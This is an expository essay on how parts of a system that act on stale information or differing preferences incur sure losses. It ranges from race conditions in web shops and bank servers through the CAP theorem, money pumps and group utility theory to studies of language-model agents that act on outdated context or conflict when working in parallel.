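Warszawski and Bailis write that all of Flexcoin's users lost their bitcoins, which seems to be an overstatement. The stolen coins came from the "hot wallet", the coins Flexcoin kept online, and the technology blog Hacking Distributed (2014) says this loss alone was too large for the company to bear. Flexcoin promised to return the coins it held offline, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin in Fresh Crisis as $600,000 Hack Forces Flexcoin Bank Closure*. All these accounts of how the theft worked rely on Flexcoin's own statement.

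### Flaws in web shops

To find out how common such flaws were, Warszawski and Bailis examined 12 programs that merchants use to run online shops from their own servers. More than two million websites used these programs, over half of all online shops by their estimate. They installed each program, placed orders as a customer would, and recorded the commands it sent to its database. Their software searched the records for commands that could overlap and produce a result that would be impossible if the shop handled one request at a time. They tested the suspicious cases by sending requests to their own shops in quick succession, and confirmed 22 flaws.

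| Rule that a customer could break | Flaws | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stock count matches the orders | 9 | The shop sells more units than it has |
| Nobody uses a voucher more often than allowed | 8 | A customer spends one gift card on several orders |
| The customer pays for everything in the order | 5 | A customer pays for a pen and also gets a laptop |

Only one of the 12 programs, Spree, had no flaws. It checked each voucher three times during checkout and locked the stock record while changing it.

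Databases let programmers group several steps into a transaction. At the strictest setting, the result is the same as if the transactions had run one after another. Five of the flaws came from weaker default settings, and a stricter setting would fix them where the database offers one. The other 17 would remain at any setting, because the programmers had not put all the steps that belonged together into one transaction.

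The study doesn't measure losses, and Warszawski and Bailis did not attack live shops. They accept that merchants may have fixed the flaws, but doubt that all have. In eight of the 22 cases they slowed the connection to the database by 200 milliseconds, so those eight flaws may be harder to exploit in practice. But shops can run into the problem without an attacker. A merchant using Magento, one of the programs, reported a stock count of −14 after putting a product on sale with 18 copies of the shop front running.

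Developers had confirmed seven of the flaws by the time the paper appeared. One developer closed the reports and blocked further comments. The developers of another program, Broadleaf, preferred to let customers use a voucher in several orders at once, because refusing it at checkout would annoy them. *RACEDB*, a more recent paper by Chen, Kwon and Lee, finds that automated tools still often miss flaws of this type.

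In the case of the pen and the laptop, a single run of the program reads the shopping cart once to calculate the price and again to list the goods, and the customer adds the laptop in between. Three of the programs avoided this by reading the cart once and using that reading for both. A customer who adds a laptop after that reading pays for a pen and receives a pen. The shop doesn't need the latest version of the cart, as long as the price and the list of goods come from the same version. This wouldn't help the bank, because its servers already had the same balance but each lacked the other's decision.

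### Three policies for the bank

The bank needs a joint policy for its servers. It could make them agree on every withdrawal before paying, give each a fixed share of the balance, or let them overdraw the account and recover the money later.

If the servers have to agree, the bank pays one spouse and refuses the other, but each withdrawal takes longer. Bailis and colleagues calculate that agreement between servers in Virginia and Oregon takes 83 milliseconds, which limits the bank to about 12 withdrawals a second from any one account. With servers in eight locations around the world, the limit is slightly over two a second. Even that is enough for a household, but it is too slow for a record that thousands of customers want to change at once.

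Giving each server a fixed share of the balance avoids the wait. If each may pay out up to $50 without checking with the other, the two can never pay out more than $100. But if the customer asks for $60 in London, the server there has to refuse, even though the account holds $100 and nobody else is withdrawing money.

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) makes the shares adjustable by treating the available money as rights to subtract, which one server can transfer to another. If Sydney transfers $10 to London, London can pay the $60 and Sydney can then pay only $40. Sydney deducts the $10 from its own share before sending the message, so neither server can spend it while the message is on its way. Until the message arrives, London's figure is out of date, but it can only be too low, so the worst result is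 that London refuses a payment unnecessarily.

Banks often choose the third policy for cash machines. A machine that loses contact with the bank still pays out up to a limit, perhaps $200 (Brewer, *CAP Twelve Years Later*, 2012). If this overdraws the account, the bank charges a fee and expects repayment. A bank can also combine policies. In an example from *Building on Quicksand* (2009), it clears cheques for less than $10,000 using one server's records but consults every server about larger ones. The paper calls decisions based on local records "guesses", which a business may have to follow with "apologies".

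| Policy | $60 requested in London only | $100 requested in both cities | $60 requested in London during a network break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each server checks its own copy | Pays | Pays both and loses $100 | Pays |
| The servers agree first | Pays after a delay | Pays one after a delay | Doesn't pay until the break ends |
| Each server has a fixed share of $50 | Refuses | Refuses both | Refuses |
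| The bank recovers overdrafts later | Pays | Pays both and claims $100 back | Pays |

The value of the last policy depends on how much the bank gets back. Suppose one withdrawal in 1,000 causes a $200 overdraft, and the bank recovers 90% of the money. Overdrafts then cost it an average of 2 cents per withdrawal, well below the 50 cents it earns. It would break even if 2.5% of withdrawals caused an overdraft, or 0.25% if it recovered nothing. Flexcoin was in a much worse position to recover money than a bank with a customer's name and address, because its attacker had used a newly created username.

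The limit on each machine also has to account for customers who visit several machines. If ten machines lose contact and each pays out up to $200, a customer who visits all of them can take $2,000. Brewer mentions people who withdraw money from several branches before the branches can communicate, and then flee.

### What a network break makes impossible

The last column of the table illustrates the CAP theorem, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. During a network break (a partition), a system must give up either consistency (up-to-date answers) or availability (answering every request). Eric Brewer proposed the idea in 2000. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) points out that engineers already knew of the trade-off in the 1970s.

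*Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch) gives a short proof that we can apply to the bank. A storm cuts the cable between the cities, and a customer in Sydney asks for the balance. London may have just paid out $100, leaving $0, or it may have paid out nothing, leaving $100. No message from London can reach the Sydney server, so the server can't tell the two cases apart and must do the same thing in both. If it answers $100, it is wrong in the first case, and if it answers $0, it is wrong in the second. If it waits for the cable to be repaired, the customer might never get an answer.

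A slow message causes the same problem as a lost one, because the server can't tell which it is waiting for. Brewer says a program eventually reaches a time limit and must either cancel the request or go ahead without the missing information. Retrying the connection only postpones that choice.

Brewer also warns against reading the theorem as a permanent choice of two properties out of three. Breaks are rare, and between them a system can usually have both up-to-date answers and availability. It can also choose differently for different requests. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of an airline that can sell seats using old figures while the plane is mostly empty, but needs fresher figures as the plane fills up. Likewise, an hour-old balance of $10,000 is usually good enough for a $100 withdrawal.

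### Rules that servers can keep on their own

The CAP theorem is about giving correct answers, but the bank could avoid overdrafts without knowing the correct balance by refusing all withdrawals while the servers can't communicate. A more useful question is which rules the servers can keep while still approving requests.

Bailis and colleagues answer this with a strict definition of availability. A server must complete a request unless the request cancels itself or completing it would break a rule in the server's own copy of the records. If Sydney's copy shows $100, Sydney must pay a request for $100. They prove that servers can meet this definition, keep a rule and end up with matching records without coordinating exactly when combining their changes can't break the rule. That means that if any two sets of changes start from the same records and each keeps the rule separately, the rule still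 holds after the servers combine them.

Withdrawals fail this test if the balance must not fall below zero. Two servers that each see a balance of $100 can each pay out $100 without breaking the rule, but the combined result is −$100. Deposits pass because two servers that only add money can't make the balance negative.

| Rule | Change | Can each server act alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The balance is never below zero | Deposits | Yes |
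| The balance is never below zero | Withdrawals | No |
| No two employees share an ID number | A manager chooses the number | No |
| No two employees share an ID number | Each server assigns numbers from its own range | Yes |
| The system always has at least one user | Each server deletes a user | No |

Servers can follow many rules without consulting each other. Bailis and colleagues examined TPC-C, a standard database test that simulates a wholesaler's business, and found that this was true of ten of its 12 rules. The other two require consecutive order numbers, so they had a single server assign the numbers in each sales district. Their system handled 12.7 million new orders a second on 200 servers, about 25 times the best earlier result. Parts can therefore often act on old information without harming the whole, provided that the designers have written down every rule that matters. Brewer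 warns that writing them all down is difficult. A system that keeps its copies up to date tends to satisfy even rules its designers never thought of.

Fixed shares are consistent with the theorem. They replace one rule about the total with a separate rule for each server, which that server can check alone. But they give up availability in the strict sense, because the London server refuses to pay out $60 even when its copy of the balance shows $100.

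The traders' joint policies were safe only because every part could decline at no cost. Under the strict definition, the servers cannot decline. If both spouses ask for $100 during a break, both servers must pay, and the account is certain to be overdrawn. A real bank can refuse, but it loses business when it does.

Suppose each refusal costs the bank $1 in lost business, and it can't recover overdrafts. If both spouses request money during a break, paying both costs $100 and refusing both costs $2. The bank does best to decide in advance that only London may pay, which costs $1. The women with the hats could protect their purse in a similar way, by naming one seller. Brewer describes systems like this, in which a home server can continue when the others can't.

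The best policy changes if most of Sydney's customers are withdrawing on their own. Let q be the probability, when Sydney receives a request for $100, that London is paying out the same money. Refusing costs $1 and paying costs an average of 100q dollars, so Sydney should pay if q is below 1%. That policy has the lowest average cost, but the bank loses $100 whenever two requests coincide. Even if the bank knows that two requests are coming during a break, it can't get the loss below $1.

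## A committee whose members want different things

The bank wanted both its servers to pay out each dollar only once. But the members of a committee may want different things, and then a trader can take their money even if they agree about every fact.

Suppose a club owns a holiday cottage, and a committee of three votes on any offer to exchange it. There are three cottages, A, B and C, with the same market value. From best to worst, member 1 ranks them A, B, C, member 2 ranks them B, C, A, and member 3 ranks them C, A, B. The club starts with A, and a trader offers it three swaps in turn, each for a $100 fee from the club's account. Every member thinks $100 is a small price for a cottage she likes better.

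| Offer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap A for C | No | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Swap C for B | Yes | Yes | No | Accepted |
| Swap B for A | Yes | No | Yes | Accepted |

The club ends up with the cottage it started with and $300 less. All three members would rather have kept A and the money. No member's ranking contains a cycle, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a pattern known as Condorcet's paradox.

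Requiring a larger majority may not help. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a cycle of 100 options in which each option ranks below the next in 99 of 100 rankings. The example is about one person who compares the options in 100 respects, but a committee of 100 members could have the same rankings.

If the members instantly shared everything they know, including surveyors' reports, the trader's plans and one another's rankings, their votes would stay the same, because they already rank the cottages as they really are. The trader doesn't need private information either. He makes the same three offers whatever the state of the world, so there is no selection. The two traders at the firm could not have suffered a sure loss under those conditions, because each would have accepted only trades that were good for the firm on average. The club's members have no agreed measure of what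 is good for the club.

### If the members see it coming

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that people who see where the trades are leading can refuse them. If the committee knows about all three offers, it might turn down the first. Rabinowicz finds that an agent that reasons backwards accepts the first swap and refuses the second, as the dean's candidate did once she knew what was coming. The committee would vote the same way, because members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The club pays $100 for a cottage that a majority likes better and makes no further trades.

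Rabinowicz then makes the trader more persistent. There are still three rounds, but if the committee refuses a swap, the trader offers the same one again in the next round. In the last round, a majority will accept whatever swap is on offer. The committee therefore ends up with A and $300 less if it also accepts in the first two rounds, or with B and $200 less if it refuses once. Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, even at the extra $100, so the committee accepts every time.

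This reasoning assumes that the committee would expect to vote sensibly even after an irrational vote. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids that assumption by using the same sequence the dean used against the candidate who looked ahead. The trader first asks for $100 to leave the club with A for good. If the committee refuses, the trader offers B, and if it refuses again, C. Members 1 and 3 vote to pay because they expect the club to end up with B otherwise. Because each acceptance ends the dealing, the committee never has to predict how it would vote after a mistake.

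The price can be much higher. Suppose a majority would always pay one cent more for the better cottage in each pair, however much the club was already paying. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a list of offers that starts with A for $1,000,000.02, then B for a cent less, then C for another cent less, and so on down to C for one cent. An agent that reasons backwards through the list accepts the first offer and pays over a million dollars to keep what it already had.

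Before paying, the members would surely notice that they all prefer to keep A without paying. They could sign a binding agreement to refuse every offer. The philosopher Edward McClennen recommends that individuals likewise make a plan and stick to it, which he calls resolute choice. Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute agent can't be pumped, but he doesn't think rationality requires people to be resolute.

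The committee would also have trouble choosing its plan. One majority prefers ending up with C to keeping A, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers A to B, so majority voting doesn't rank the three plans. The members can agree to reject any plan that costs money and ends with A, but their votes don't identify a best plan among the rest. The two traders, by contrast, could rank their joint policies by expected dollars, and the best one could not bring a sure loss.

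Rabinowicz doubts that exploitability alone proves an agent irrational, because we should also ask whether its preferences have good grounds. That seems right about the members, whose rankings are all reasonable. The voting rule is harder to defend, since it led to a result that all three members oppose.

### Unanimous consent

The committee could require every member's consent. Each swap in the table has one opponent, so the club would refuse all three and keep A. If it had started with B or C, it would have kept that instead.

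A committee like this has incomplete preferences. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it likes one at least as much as the other. The committee doesn't prefer A to C or C to A, and it isn't indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, it would swap A for C plus $10, and C for A plus $10. But member 1 may veto the first swap, and member 3 may veto the second. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this lack of both preference and indifference a preferential gap.

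In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argued that such a committee can't be money-pumped. Suppose each member has a utility for every outcome, and the committee accepts a trade only if it lowers no member's utility. Then no series of accepted trades can leave any member worse off. Returning to the same outcome with less money would leave every member worse off, so at least one of them must veto a step along the way. Wentworth also argued that any agent with a finite number of options and no cycles in its preferences behaves like a unanimous committee with enough members. In his example, an agent wouldn't swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one or the reverse, but prefers a pizza with both toppings to either. This agent behaves like a committee of two, with one member who wants mushrooms and one who wants pepperoni.

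To avoid being money-pumped, the members need to notice small losses, as an example Rabinowicz takes from Schumm shows. Three boxes each contain a red, a blue and a green Christmas ornament. Suppose one committee member cares only about red, one only about blue and one only about green, and nobody can tell very similar shades apart. The second box has a noticeably better blue than the first, the third a noticeably better green than the second, and the first a noticeably better red than the third. All the other differences between the boxes are too small to see. A committee that swaps whenever someone sees an improvement and nobody sees a loss will trade the first box for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first again. A trader who charges for each swap can profit if his fees are also too small to be noticed by the members who see no improvement.

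Nate Soares raised a different objection to Wentworth's conclusion and persuaded him that unanimous committees pass up available gains. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) makes the case with two people, David and John, who choose pizzas together. David's utilities are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy. John's are 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only swaps on offer, they never get from mushroom to pepperoni.

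They could sign a contract that gives up both vetoes, but this may be a bad deal for one of them. Suppose that on 25 of 100 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 75 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they give up both vetoes, David is worse off. *Why Not Subagents?* solves this by randomizing. Here, John gives up his veto completely, and a random draw at the signing gives David a 1/3 chance of losing his.

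| Average over 100 evenings | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total utility | John's total utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep their vetoes | 25 | 75 | 0 | 250 | 125 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 25 | 75 | 225 | 250 |
| John gives up his, David's depends on the draw | 0 | 75 | 25 | 275 | 150 |

The last contract replaces 25 mushroom pizzas with 25 pepperoni ones and leaves the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged on average, so both David and John expect to gain. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that agents with gaps like these have a reason to fill them, and will end up maximizing a single utility function. It acknowledges that David and John might disagree about which offers are coming, and then there may be no contract that both find attractive. It also notes that its basic model has them look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

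*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes between avoiding every money pump and taking every certain gain. An agent can avoid every money pump and still miss some certain gains. The speaker who represents Wentworth expects many real systems to avoid money pumps but few to take every certain gain. Under unanimous consent, the pizza committee avoids every money pump but misses some certain gains.

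### Refusing what is worse than an earlier option

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defends incomplete preferences, partly because he hopes to use them to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. He thinks an agent can have them without needing a veto over every trade. Suppose the cottage committee will accept any swap unless it prefers what it already has. The trader offers to swap the committee's A for B, and then to swap B back for A if the committee pays $100. The committee has no preference between A and B, or between B and A with $100 less, so it might accept both offers and lose $100.

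The committee isn't forced to trade B for A with $100 less, since it could keep B without going against any preference. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The committee gave up A, so under this policy it must refuse A with $100 less and keep B.

Thornley also argues that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as it knows what offers are coming and its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. Suppose an agent can keep X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. It will go on only if at least one of them isn't worse than X. The policy could make the agent act against its preferences if it ruled out Y for being worse than X, and the agent liked Z even less than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, so the agent would have kept X.

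In an online reply to Thornley, Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to follow the policy at the second choice. It can no longer choose A, so the fact that it once could have should not matter. The underlying principle, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. If that is correct, and an irrational series of choices must include an irrational choice, the fault lies in the incomplete preferences.

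Gustafsson's objection is stronger against a person than against a committee. A person who has forgotten about A might reasonably see nothing wrong with A for $100. But a committee can write Thornley's policy into its rules, and all its members have a reason to want it there, since it protects them from a loss they would all regret. A committee can therefore avoid the loss without completing its preferences. This doesn't refute Gustafsson, who is asking what reason there is to follow the rule afterwards, not whether it is useful to adopt in advance.

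Thornley gives a similar answer to the pizza example. If David and John have a mushroom pizza and know they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, they should make both swaps. If they don't know about the second swap, they won't know what they missed, so missing it gives them no reason to change their preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* had already argued that someone else might change their preferences, such as a designer who knows which offers are likely.

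In the example of the 100 evenings, neither swap leads to the other, so looking ahead within an evening isn't enough. David and John have to choose a policy for all the evenings together. From outside, their best policies will look like those of an agent with a single utility function, even if the two men still disagree about anchovies.

### Adding up the members' utilities

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what such a utility function must look like. His theorem assumes that each member's preferences conform to expected utility theory, that the group's do too, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. It also assumes the Pareto condition: if every member likes X at least as much as Y, so does the group, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers X, so does the group. Under these assumptions, the group's utility for any outcome o is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart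 from a constant that doesn't affect any choice:

U(o) = w_1 × u_1(o) + … + w_n × u_n(o), with every weight above zero

With equal weights, the pizza committee has a utility of 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy and 5 for pepperoni. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If David's weight is twice John's, the committee has a utility of 4 for mushroom and 7 for each of the others. It can then leave the choice between anchovy and pepperoni to chance, as in the random contract.

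A committee that ranks options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities can't have cyclic preferences. Suppose each member of the cottage committee has a utility of 2 for her favourite, 1 for her second choice and 0 for her last. With equal weights, every cottage scores 3, so the committee wouldn't pay anything for a swap.

Harsanyi's result fails when members differ in both their values and their probabilities. Suppose Ruth and Paul are considering a plan to build a jetty if the summer is wet and a tennis court if it is dry. Ruth assigns a utility of 10 to a jetty and −10 to a court, whatever the weather, and Paul does the reverse. Ruth thinks the probability of a wet summer is 0.8, and Paul thinks it is 0.2. Ruth's expected utility for the plan is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and so is Paul's. If building nothing has a utility of zero for both, they both prefer the plan.

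With equal weights, however, the jetty and the court each have a total utility of zero. A committee that maximized this total would be indifferent to the plan, and would reject it if it cost a dollar that Ruth and Paul were both happy to pay. To respect all their shared preferences, the committee has to give each outcome o in each state s a value of:

w_1 × p_1(s) × u_1(o) + w_2 × p_2(s) × u_2(o)

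If w_1 and w_2 are equal, Ruth's wishes count four times as much as Paul's in a wet summer and a quarter as much in a dry one. The committee then wants a jetty in wet weather and a court in dry weather, although neither member's wishes depend on the weather. If Ruth's weight were more than four times Paul's, the committee would want a jetty in any weather, but her wishes would still count for more relative to his in a wet summer than in a dry one. This dependence on the weather disappears only if one of the weights is zero, which means ignoring either Ruth or Paul.

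Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general result of this kind in 1979. They considered procedures that combine the members' probabilities separately from their utilities. If such a procedure has to work for any set of members and never choose an option when everyone prefers an available alternative, the group's probabilities must always be those of one member. Philippe Mongin reached a similar conclusion in 1995 using Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which derives probabilities from preferences. When the members' beliefs and values are varied enough, a group that conforms to the theory and respects unanimous preferences has to follow a single member.

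The Pareto condition isn't obviously right in such cases. Ruth and Paul both want the plan only because they disagree about the weather, and Mongin later called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". A committee might reasonably overrule them, but it would still need to decide whose probabilities to use.

Parts that differ only through staleness don't have this problem, because they share one set of values and so have no competing utilities to weigh. They can combine their evidence using their common prior. Combining the evidence can also mean overruling parts that all agree. Suppose two branches start by giving frost a probability of 1/2, and each receives an independent forecast of frost from a source that is right 60% of the time. Each branch then gives frost a probability of 0.6 and refuses to pay 65 cents for a $1 bet on it. With both forecasts, the probability is 0.36 / (0.36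 + 0.16), or about 0.69, and the bet is worth buying. Neither branch would object, because each would reach the same figure if it had the other's forecast.

### Share the information and offer the trades again

This suggests a way to test why an agent has suffered a sure loss. The tester gives every part everything the other parts know, including what they have just decided, and then makes the same offers at the same prices. The loss will disappear if it was due only to stale information, but it can remain if it was due to different preferences or priors.

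| Agent | Result of the original trades | Result after sharing information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee firm with one late frost warning | Loses $50 | No sure loss: the second branch refuses to sell at $225 |
| Two traders, one with news | Lose $40 | Gain $10: the stale trader refuses |
| Couple with different priors | Lose $20 | Lose $20 |
| Cottage committee with majority voting | Loses $300 | Loses $300 |

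The test detects any kind of difference in information. If the three women with the hats told one another what they saw, nobody would sell the second bet when it was bound to lose, even though none of them had older information than the others. To separate staleness from other differences, we also have to look at when each part learned what it knew.

This test works only if the person making the offers knows nothing beyond the parts' pooled information. Otherwise, the parts could still lose money after sharing what they know, even if their preferences and priors are the same, as in the bet with the bookmaker who had already seen the coin.

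New information can also hide a difference in priors. If the husband's forecast had made it certain that tomorrow would be dry, his wife would have agreed with him once she heard it, even if she had started out as a pessimist. She would then appear, on this test, only to have been out of date. Repeating the test on an evening without a forecast would reveal the disagreement.

People may also behave differently the second time because they remember the first. The cottage committee might refuse the trader's offers only because it has already lost $300 to him. Its preferences would still be cyclic, and a trader with a less familiar series of offers could exploit them.

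The test can be most misleading when parts hide information because their aims differ. Suppose the manager of the coffee firm's first branch receives 10% of its profits. After the frost warning, a trader offers her a sack for $265. It is worth $275, so her branch makes $10 and she gets $1. The trader bought the sack from the second branch for $225, so the firm has lost $40, plus her bonus. She kept the warning to herself because the second branch would not have sold the sack if it had known, and she would have missed out on her dollar.

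The second branch's information was stale because the manager wanted something different from what the firm wanted. An auditor who copies the warning to both branches will see the loss disappear and may conclude that the firm needs a faster way to send messages, but the manager wouldn't use it.

Members can also ignore information they receive. If the second branch knows that the manager gains from misleading it, it may reasonably disbelieve her warnings, including the true ones. An auditor who checks only whether the messages arrived would see that the loss remained and might blame it on different priors.

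It helps to run the test twice. In the first run, the auditor makes sure that every part has all the information and can verify it. In the second, the auditor only gives the parts an easy and reliable way to share information, and lets them decide whether to use it. If the loss disappears in the first run but not the second, the parts may have different aims, or they may not have realised which information mattered, so the auditor still has to find out why they didn't share it.

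## Language-model agents acting on old observations

The manager of the coffee branch hid the frost warning because she wanted her dollar. Copies of a language model that work for one user can act on old information even without such a motive. A language-model agent carries out a task with tools, such as programs that read files, open web pages or make payments. Before choosing each step, the model receives a record of the task so far, called its context, which contains the user's instructions, the model's earlier output and whatever the tools have returned.

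When a tool returns the contents of a file, the copy in the agent's context stays the same even if somebody later changes the file. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of an online shop with a free-shipping threshold of 100. An agent reads the threshold in a settings file, and somebody then lowers it to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent wrongly says no.

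An agent can avoid harm from a stale copy like this by reading the file again before answering, but the old text usually stays in the context. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that agent software normally only adds to the context, partly so that the model can reuse its calculations on the earlier text. A correction therefore appears further down, and the model has to work out which version is current.

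### Changing files just after an agent reads them

Liu and colleagues tested how often old observations lead to wrong answers. They took 40 tasks from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several documents. For each task, they saved the documents as files and replaced at least one true fact with a false one, such as a different name or year. As soon as an agent read the false version, their software restored the true one. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the restored file.

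Some agents got no help. Others got an alert, a line of text naming the file that had changed. A third group had a tool that showed a diff, the old and new text side by side, and couldn't answer until they had seen an up-to-date diff. The last group used Concord, a program that repairs the context automatically. For comparison, the models also did the tasks with files that never changed.

| Correct answers out of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
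| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Diff | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Automatic repair | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Files never changed | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when the files stayed the same, so the questions were not too hard for them. Without help, the agents had no sign that anything had changed, and their mistakes were like the second coffee branch's $225 price.

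Mistakes made after an alert are harder to excuse. Liu and colleagues found that GLM 5.2 reread a file after an alert in 18 tasks and got 17 of them right. In the other 22 tasks it didn't reread the file, and it got only 6 right. In 14 of those 22, the alert came only when the agent was already trying to answer, but it could still have checked. An agent that knows a file has changed and can easily read the new version is making a mistake if it relies on the old one. Having stale information doesn't excuse it, just as it didn't excuse the trader when he could have refused the bookmaker's offer.

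Concord records which file each observation came from and detects when an edit changes that file, so it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. If the edit is small, Concord corrects the text in the context. If it is large, Concord removes the old text from what the model receives and makes the agent read the file again. Across the three models, Concord used 46% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) than the diffs did.

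Every task was set up with a false fact that the software corrected at the worst possible moment, so a score of 20 out of 40 is weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. If one in 100 of the facts an agent relies on changed between reading and use, and the agent missed half of those changes, old observations would cause errors in 0.5% of cases. The study doesn't measure how often files change this way in ordinary work.

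Concord's perfect score also comes from favourable conditions. The version Liu and colleagues tested detects only edits made with one tool. It also doesn't correct conclusions an agent has already drawn from an old observation. If the shop's agent has written a note that an order of 60 doesn't qualify for free shipping, Concord can correct the threshold but will leave the note in place.

### Prices that change before an agent buys

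Computer security researchers call a gap between checking something and acting on it a "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU) problem. The bank's servers had such a gap between reading the balance and paying out. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for similar gaps in 66 tasks for language-model agents, including banking, travel and office work. For example, an agent might check that an hour is free in somebody's calendar and then book a meeting for that hour after a colleague has already taken it.

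Lilienthal and Hong judged by hand that 56 of the 66 tasks could go wrong in this way, but they didn't attack the agents to see how many would fail. They also found these vulnerabilities hard to detect automatically. Their program, which looked only at descriptions of the tools, caught 25% of them when it had the correct sequence of steps for each task, and 14% when it had the agent's own plans. Combining the check and the action into one tool worked better, since the model didn't have to run between them. In the tasks that used the messaging service Slack, this cut the average time between check and action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

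In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed web pages while agents were deciding what to do. They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages of their own and five real websites. In one test, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the agent looks, but the price has risen to $700 by the time it clicks. On other pages, a share price started to fall, an item sold out, or the bidding in an auction passed the user's limit.

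All ten agents failed every test in which a price or another figure changed. Three of them did better when the layout changed, for example when a pop-up covered the button they wanted. These three identified a button by its place in the page's code, while the others clicked on a position on the screen. Identifying the right button didn't help with the ticket, because the button was the same at $700 as at $500.

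The agents can easily act on outdated information because a model typically takes 5 to 15 seconds to choose a step, and the page can change during that time. Jiang and colleagues wrote a program that monitors the page while the model is working and cancels the click if anything important has changed. They tried it on one agent, running each of the 14 tests ten times, and the program prevented every failure. Warning the agent in its instructions to watch for changes made no measurable difference.

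About 0.13 seconds pass between the program's last check and the click, so a page can still change in time to cause a mistake. A website's operator would have difficulty timing a change to fall within that gap because they can't predict exactly when the model will finish. The program can also cancel clicks unnecessarily, since many pages change constantly as new advertisements load.

### Agents that work at the same time

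A user can divide a job among several agents, each with its own context. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to organise these agents' memory. Agents that share one store of information can overwrite one another's work or use an entry that another agent is about to replace. If each agent keeps its own store, the copies become inconsistent unless the agents exchange updates. Most real systems combine the two approaches.

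Lyu and colleagues recorded a fault between two agents managing a group of online services. Agent A had to find every service running a faulty version of its software and restore the good version. Agent B had to make a test copy of one of those services, running the same version as the original.

Agent A listed the services before the test copy existed. Agent B then read which version the original was running, and made the test copy less than two seconds later. About two seconds after that, agent A repaired the original and two other services. The test copy was still running the faulty version, but both agents reported success. Agent A saw the test copy in its final check, but judged that it wasn't part of the job.

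Agent B had copied the version that was running at the time, so its information was correct when it acted. The fault came from the order of events. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the good version. If B had finished first, A would have found the test copy on its list and repaired it. Each agent relied on something the other was changing. Giving them different things to change would not have helped, because they already changed different things.

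Lyu and colleagues compared their system, CoAgent, with two standard solutions from database design, locks and retries. Locks prevent an agent from changing a record while another agent is using it. Retries let agents work freely, but an agent must start again if the information it used has changed by the time it finishes. CoAgent notifies an agent when something it has read has changed and lets the agent decide what to redo.

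| Method, in the test-copy case | Seconds taken | Correct result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 | Yes |
| Both at once, with no coordination | 31.8 | No |
| Both at once, with locks | 53.1 | Yes |
| Both at once, with retries | 63.7 | Yes |
| Both at once, with notifications | 32.8 | Yes |

Locks were slow because both agents began by reading widely and each then needed to change something the other had locked. The software had to stop and restart agent B. With retries, B finished its work before learning that it had to repeat it all. With a notification, B checked the original service again and changed one setting on its copy, which took 6.4 seconds.

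Across ten conflicts of this kind, agents with no coordination got a correct result in only 13% of trials. Lyu and colleagues built each conflict by hand, giving one agent a task that would interfere with the other's, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often agents clash in practice. With notifications, the agents were 1.4 times as fast as when they worked one at a time, and used about 15% more tokens. But in five of 100 trials, an agent received a notification and wrongly decided that it didn't matter.

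CoAgent also relies on undoing changes made in the wrong order, but some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be undone. An agent must wait to take such an action until every agent ahead of it in a fixed order has finished. Agents therefore can't make payments in parallel, much as the bank's servers can't when they have to agree before paying.

Developers have reported related faults in real software. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, searched 22,848 closed problem reports from 21 projects and found 944 about agents working together. In 36 of these, or about 4%, the main problem was that agents saw different versions of shared information or couldn't see one another's updates. One developer complained that the second agent in a sequence often couldn't see what the first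 had stored. Another reported that some updates disappeared from the final record when agents worked in parallel.

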